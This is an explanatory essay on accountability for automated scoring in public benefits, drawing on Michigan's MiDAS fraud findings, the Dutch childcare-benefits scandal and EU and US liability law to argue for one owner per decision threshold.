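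| Vendor | Default settings, updates, what customers may inspect | Whether customers change the defaults |
| Adopting organisation | Whether to use a score, for which action, and how people can appeal | The inner workings of a model it bought |
| Threshold-setter | The balance between the two kinds of error | The quality of the scores |
| Reviewer | Single cases, given time and authority | How many cases arrive |
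| Executive | Budgets, targets, whether to switch the system off | Problems that staff do not report |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. DWP, for instance, trained its own model for benefit advances, so it is both developer and adopter.

Suppose Ben's employer reported his wages twice, which raised his score to 0.71. The developer had given mismatched wages a lot of weight, the board had approved a threshold of 0.70, and the reviewer had five minutes for the file. If any one of the four had acted differently, Ben would have kept his benefit, so each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the mistake.

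### Explanation, repair, liability and blame

Ben may want an explanation, his money, a court judgment, or somebody to blame. The agency he dealt with has the duty to explain, even if it needs the vendor's help. The duty to repair means restoring his payments, correcting the record and covering costs such as late-rent charges. Legal liability means a court or regulator can order someone to pay. Blame is a moral judgment that someone behaved badly.

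When an agency acts on probability scores, often nobody is at fault for a wrong decision, because even a calibrated model flags some honest people. An agency that compensates people only when somebody was at fault would pay most of them nothing.

It makes more sense to treat repair as a running cost of the threshold. In the earlier invented example, threshold B flags 980 honest claimants in every 100,000 claims. If a wrongful suspension does £300 of harm, whoever approves that threshold for suspensions accepts £294,000 of harm per 100,000 claims, and could set that money aside on approval. Blame can then be kept for avoidable faults, such as ignoring Ben when he points out the duplicated wages.

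### Many hands and the nearest human

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her list to machine learning. The other three are treating faults as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. If these barriers come from how people produce software and fit it into institutions rather than from software itself, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues, then institutions can lower them.

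Blame can also land on a person who deserves little of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility could fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

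Reviewers of scores can easily become crumple zones, taking the blame for errors they had little control over. If a newspaper finds an honest claimant who lost their home, the agency can point to the official who signed the suspension without mentioning that the official had 1,780 files that month. But a reviewer does deserve blame if they had the claimant's bank statement, the time to read it and the authority to clear the case, and approved the suspension anyway.

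### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, and no person reviewed the accusations against most of them. MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions, and found that claimants had committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Although MiDAS did not calculate a probability, the case is still the best available test of who answers for an automated accusation, because the chain of agency, managers and vendors was much the same as it would be for a score.

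Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017), so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt before interest. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

A first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, as another report by the Associated Press (2017) sets out. That figure became famous, but the final one is lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 49,910 people, some with more than one case:

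| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The table leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Findings that involved an investigator held up better, though the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators. Even so, 44% of those findings were reversed, which is a terrible rate for accusations of fraud.

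In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as intentional fraud. Some alleged overpayments, however, had not occurred. Partway through the review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) linked 72% of reversals to averaged quarterly wages, a shortcut much like the one used in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports another cause, a data import fault that left the system without information it needed.

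### Suing the state

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving a job. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It withdrew the accusation in September 2015, three weeks after he sued, and later returned his money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the state can owe damages for violating its own constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages under an older one.

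The court also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy. This rule addresses the problem of many hands better than anything else in the Michigan litigation, because claimants have to show only that somebody acting for the state violated their rights, not which official or team made the mistake.

The state settled for $20 million, and Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Few of the accused shared in the settlement. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the agency had estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but an earlier ruling on time limits excluded anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. Each claimant received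 more than the state had taken from them, and 969 also received hardship awards, averaging $4,131, for events such as eviction or bankruptcy. People outside the settlement may still have recovered money, because the agency's own review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

The agency's director welcomed the settlement, saying the lawsuit had shown the limitations of the computer system. This is close to Nissenbaum's third barrier. People chose to let a computer with those limitations make findings of fraud, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state had acknowledged that no human double-checked its conclusions. Replacing the system has also been slow. The state expected a full replacement in 2025, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026) reports that only the tax functions are live and that the benefits functions are due later in 2026.

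### Suing the officials and the vendors

Patti Cahoo and others instead sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors in federal court. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what many of them controlled and is a good example of how many people can be involved.

Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments, but had no say in who was guilty and no power to stop collection. Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. Sharon Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, when the benefits side of MiDAS was almost fully in place. She had the final say over forms and changes, and her name appeared on the fraud notices under "authorized by". In August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud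 too often, she had the automatic findings switched off. But she then defended the legality of those findings to the federal Department of Labor.

The district court dismissed the claims against Singleton and two other managers but would have let a jury hear those against Geskey and Moffett-Massey. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit blocked that trial because the two had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The same court had refused them immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) because the claimants alleged that the state took their benefits without a hearing. Evidence later showed that the four remaining claimants had lost money only months or years after the notices, with several chances to appeal in between, and no earlier case had clearly made that unlawful.

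The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it would have reached the same result if staff had done everything by hand. Judge Batchelder dissented. She called the two officials "the masters of the entire MiDAS program" and argued that a jury should decide whether the notices were adequate. The majority's rule is fair to officials who could not have known the law, but it makes the first users of a new kind of system the hardest to hold liable, because courts have not yet ruled on anything similar.

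The vendors did not have this immunity. The consultancy CSG had helped to write the specification, which called for a system able to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". It had also recommended spreading a claimant's earnings evenly when there was no better information. But CSG had advised the agency to tell claimants clearly that the questionnaire was about fraud, and the agency ignored that advice. FAST Enterprises configured the software and had promised that it would comply with the law.

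FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The district court rejected this defence, since Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software is not a representative. FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that could be sued. The appeals court had answered in 2019 that "MiDAS did not create itself". The district court left a jury to decide whether the two companies had caused the harm, but no jury ever ruled on the question. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reports that the claimants dropped the case in January 2024.

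In Michigan, the state paid, two senior officials had immunity, and the vendors settled before a court could rule on their share of the responsibility. Nobody in the case became a crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The larger problem was that individuals were harder to hold responsible than the state.

### The Dutch model and the Dutch rules

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal also involved a risk model, but the dates do not fit very well with the claim some people make that an algorithm ruined families. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the office's risk-classification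 model used nationality from March 2016 to October 2018.

The model helped choose which applications an official would examine, and the recovery rules determined what happened to a family afterwards. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 of it, and a parent can prove payments of only €11,800. Under a proportionate rule, the tax office would reclaim about €167, but under its all-or-nothing reading of the law it would reclaim the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

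The recovery rules caused most of the harm. If they had been proportionate, a family that the model picked unfairly would have faced an intrusive check and perhaps a small bill. Under the harsh rules, families who had made real but trivial mistakes would have owed thousands even if the model had been perfect. The model made this harm more likely to fall on people with foreign nationalities, which is a serious wrong in itself, but it was not the only source of that bias. The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

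The government's redress schemes separate the faults in a similar way. *Schemes*, from the benefits office Toeslagen, lists one for parents whom officials treated with bias, another for those who suffered from excessively strict rules, and a third for those who did owe money but whom officials wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence. Toeslagen's *Compensation scheme* defines bias as assuming from the start that parents were probably not entitled to the benefit, and so giving them little or no chance to prove otherwise. Under this definition, officials can be biased whether or not they use a score.

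### Fines, compensation and a fallen government

The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a fraud blacklist, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The blacklist held at least 244,273 people, some of whom the office merely suspected. The second fine included €750,000 for inaccurate data and €450,000 for failing to ask the office's data protection officer for advice while assessing the risks, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

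Computable reports that the first fine formally went to the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, as head of the tax office. The tax publisher Nextens remarks that the second fine was in effect the government fining itself, and the same is true of the first. The public finding of discrimination probably mattered more than the money.

Compensation may cost about 2,000 times as much as the two fines combined. Every affected household can get €30,000, and parents with larger losses can apply for more. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and the government had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The total may reach €14 billion, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS, carried by DutchNews.nl.

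Some compensation may have gone to parents who were not entitled to it. NL Times (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC put their number at about 20,000. At €30,000 each, that would be €600 million. The ministry neither confirmed nor explicitly denied the figure. It said officials believed the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they accepted parents' word that they had never received one. After parents had faced years of demands for perfect paperwork, it was reasonable to give them the benefit of the doubt, but doing so reduced the risk of rejecting valid claims by increasing the risk of paying invalid ones.

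The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next cabinet. Sandra Palmen, a civil servant whose 2017 advice to compensate all the victims was ignored, became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024). Regulators are still checking the tax office, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), from February, assesses the office's plan for testing the tools it uses to select people.

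### Which route leads to whom

| Route | Who answers | What the wronged person gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the state | The agency or government | A reversal, sometimes damages | Short time limits, slow courts |
| Data-protection fine | The organisation that uses the data | Nothing directly | Weak pressure on public bodies |
| Senior managers' duties | A named individual | Nothing directly | Mostly limited to finance |
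| Discrimination claim against a vendor | The vendor, as its customer's agent | Damages | Useless if the error was not discriminatory |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer | Compensation without proof of fault | Leaves out purely financial loss |

Data protection law also lets people sue for compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but they have to show that the organisation broke the law and that this caused the harm.

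Britain's rules for senior managers in finance come closest to making an individual responsible for a system. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not properly managing the supplier behind a disastrous computer migration. A manager can therefore be held responsible for a vendor's work. U.S. regulators can also penalize individuals, as FinCEN did with LaFontaine of U.S. Bank.

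Vendors may also be liable as agents. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. American discrimination law covers employers' agents, and in July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was one. It reasoned that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

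The reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday* resembles that in the SCHUFA ruling, since a vendor faces more legal risk the more its customers let its product make the decision. That reasoning would not help Ben much, whose problem was a duplicated wage record. It also depends on employment statutes that mention agents, so it would not automatically apply to vendors of fraud scores.

### What a defective product does not pay for

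The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective.

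The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It omits purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which are the usual results of a wrong score. If Ben loses a month's benefit, falls behind on his rent and pays to borrow money, he cannot claim for those losses under the directive, though he might have a claim if the suspension makes him clinically depressed.

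The claimant would still have to prove a defect. A model whose scores of 0.71 are right 71% of the time is working as designed, and the fault may lie with the agency that stops payments on such odds. Public agencies that build their own models are probably outside the directive, because it covers commercial products. However, a company that substantially modifies another company's product can become liable as its manufacturer, so banks that retrain a vendor's model ought to check whether this applies to them.

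A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with other losses. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts presume in some cases that a careless use of AI had caused the harmful output. This would have made existing national claims easier to prove, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them, without creating a new right to compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore depend on data protection law and on national rules, which vary by country.

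### One owner for each threshold

An organisation could avoid some of this confusion by naming one person to answer for each threshold. Claimants, auditors and journalists would know whom to ask. That person would have a reason to learn how many honest people the threshold flags, and nobody could later claim that the threshold came with the software. Finland does something similar by holding officials responsible for the automated rules they approve.

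The Michigan case shows that naming an owner achieves little by itself. Moffett-Massey was close to being a named owner, since her name was on the notices and she had the final say on changes. But she inherited a nearly finished system that two vendors had shaped, and she said she had been unaware of any "issues" with it. When claimants tried to hold her liable, the law protected her. An owner with less power than she had would be a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

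The main objection is that the owner of a threshold may control neither the model nor the data. If an owner approves a threshold of 0.70 and the vendor then updates the model so that scores rise by 0.05, everyone who used to score between 0.65 and 0.70 loses their payments, even though the owner changed nothing. It would be unfair to blame the owner for the update, but reasonable to ask why the vendor could install it without the owner's consent.

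The owner should therefore have the power to refuse a new version of the model, order tests, and stop the triggered action at once. Whoever runs the data and the model should be required to warn the owner of changes. If the organisation will not grant the owner those powers, it should name as owner somebody more senior who already has them.

Personal responsibility can also distort the threshold. In the earlier example, a missed fraud cost £900 and a wrongful suspension £300, so the best threshold was 0.25. An owner who expects nine times as much trouble over a missed fraud as over a wrongful suspension would be safest setting it at 0.10, and would suspend many more honest people. The organisation has to judge owners on both kinds of error, and on whether they took reasonable steps.

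Ben should be able to claim compensation from the agency without first finding out whether the owner, the vendor or his employer was at fault, as people wronged by Michigan can now claim from the state. The agency can then recover the money from its vendor if their contract allows it, and the agency is far better placed than Ben to negotiate that contract.
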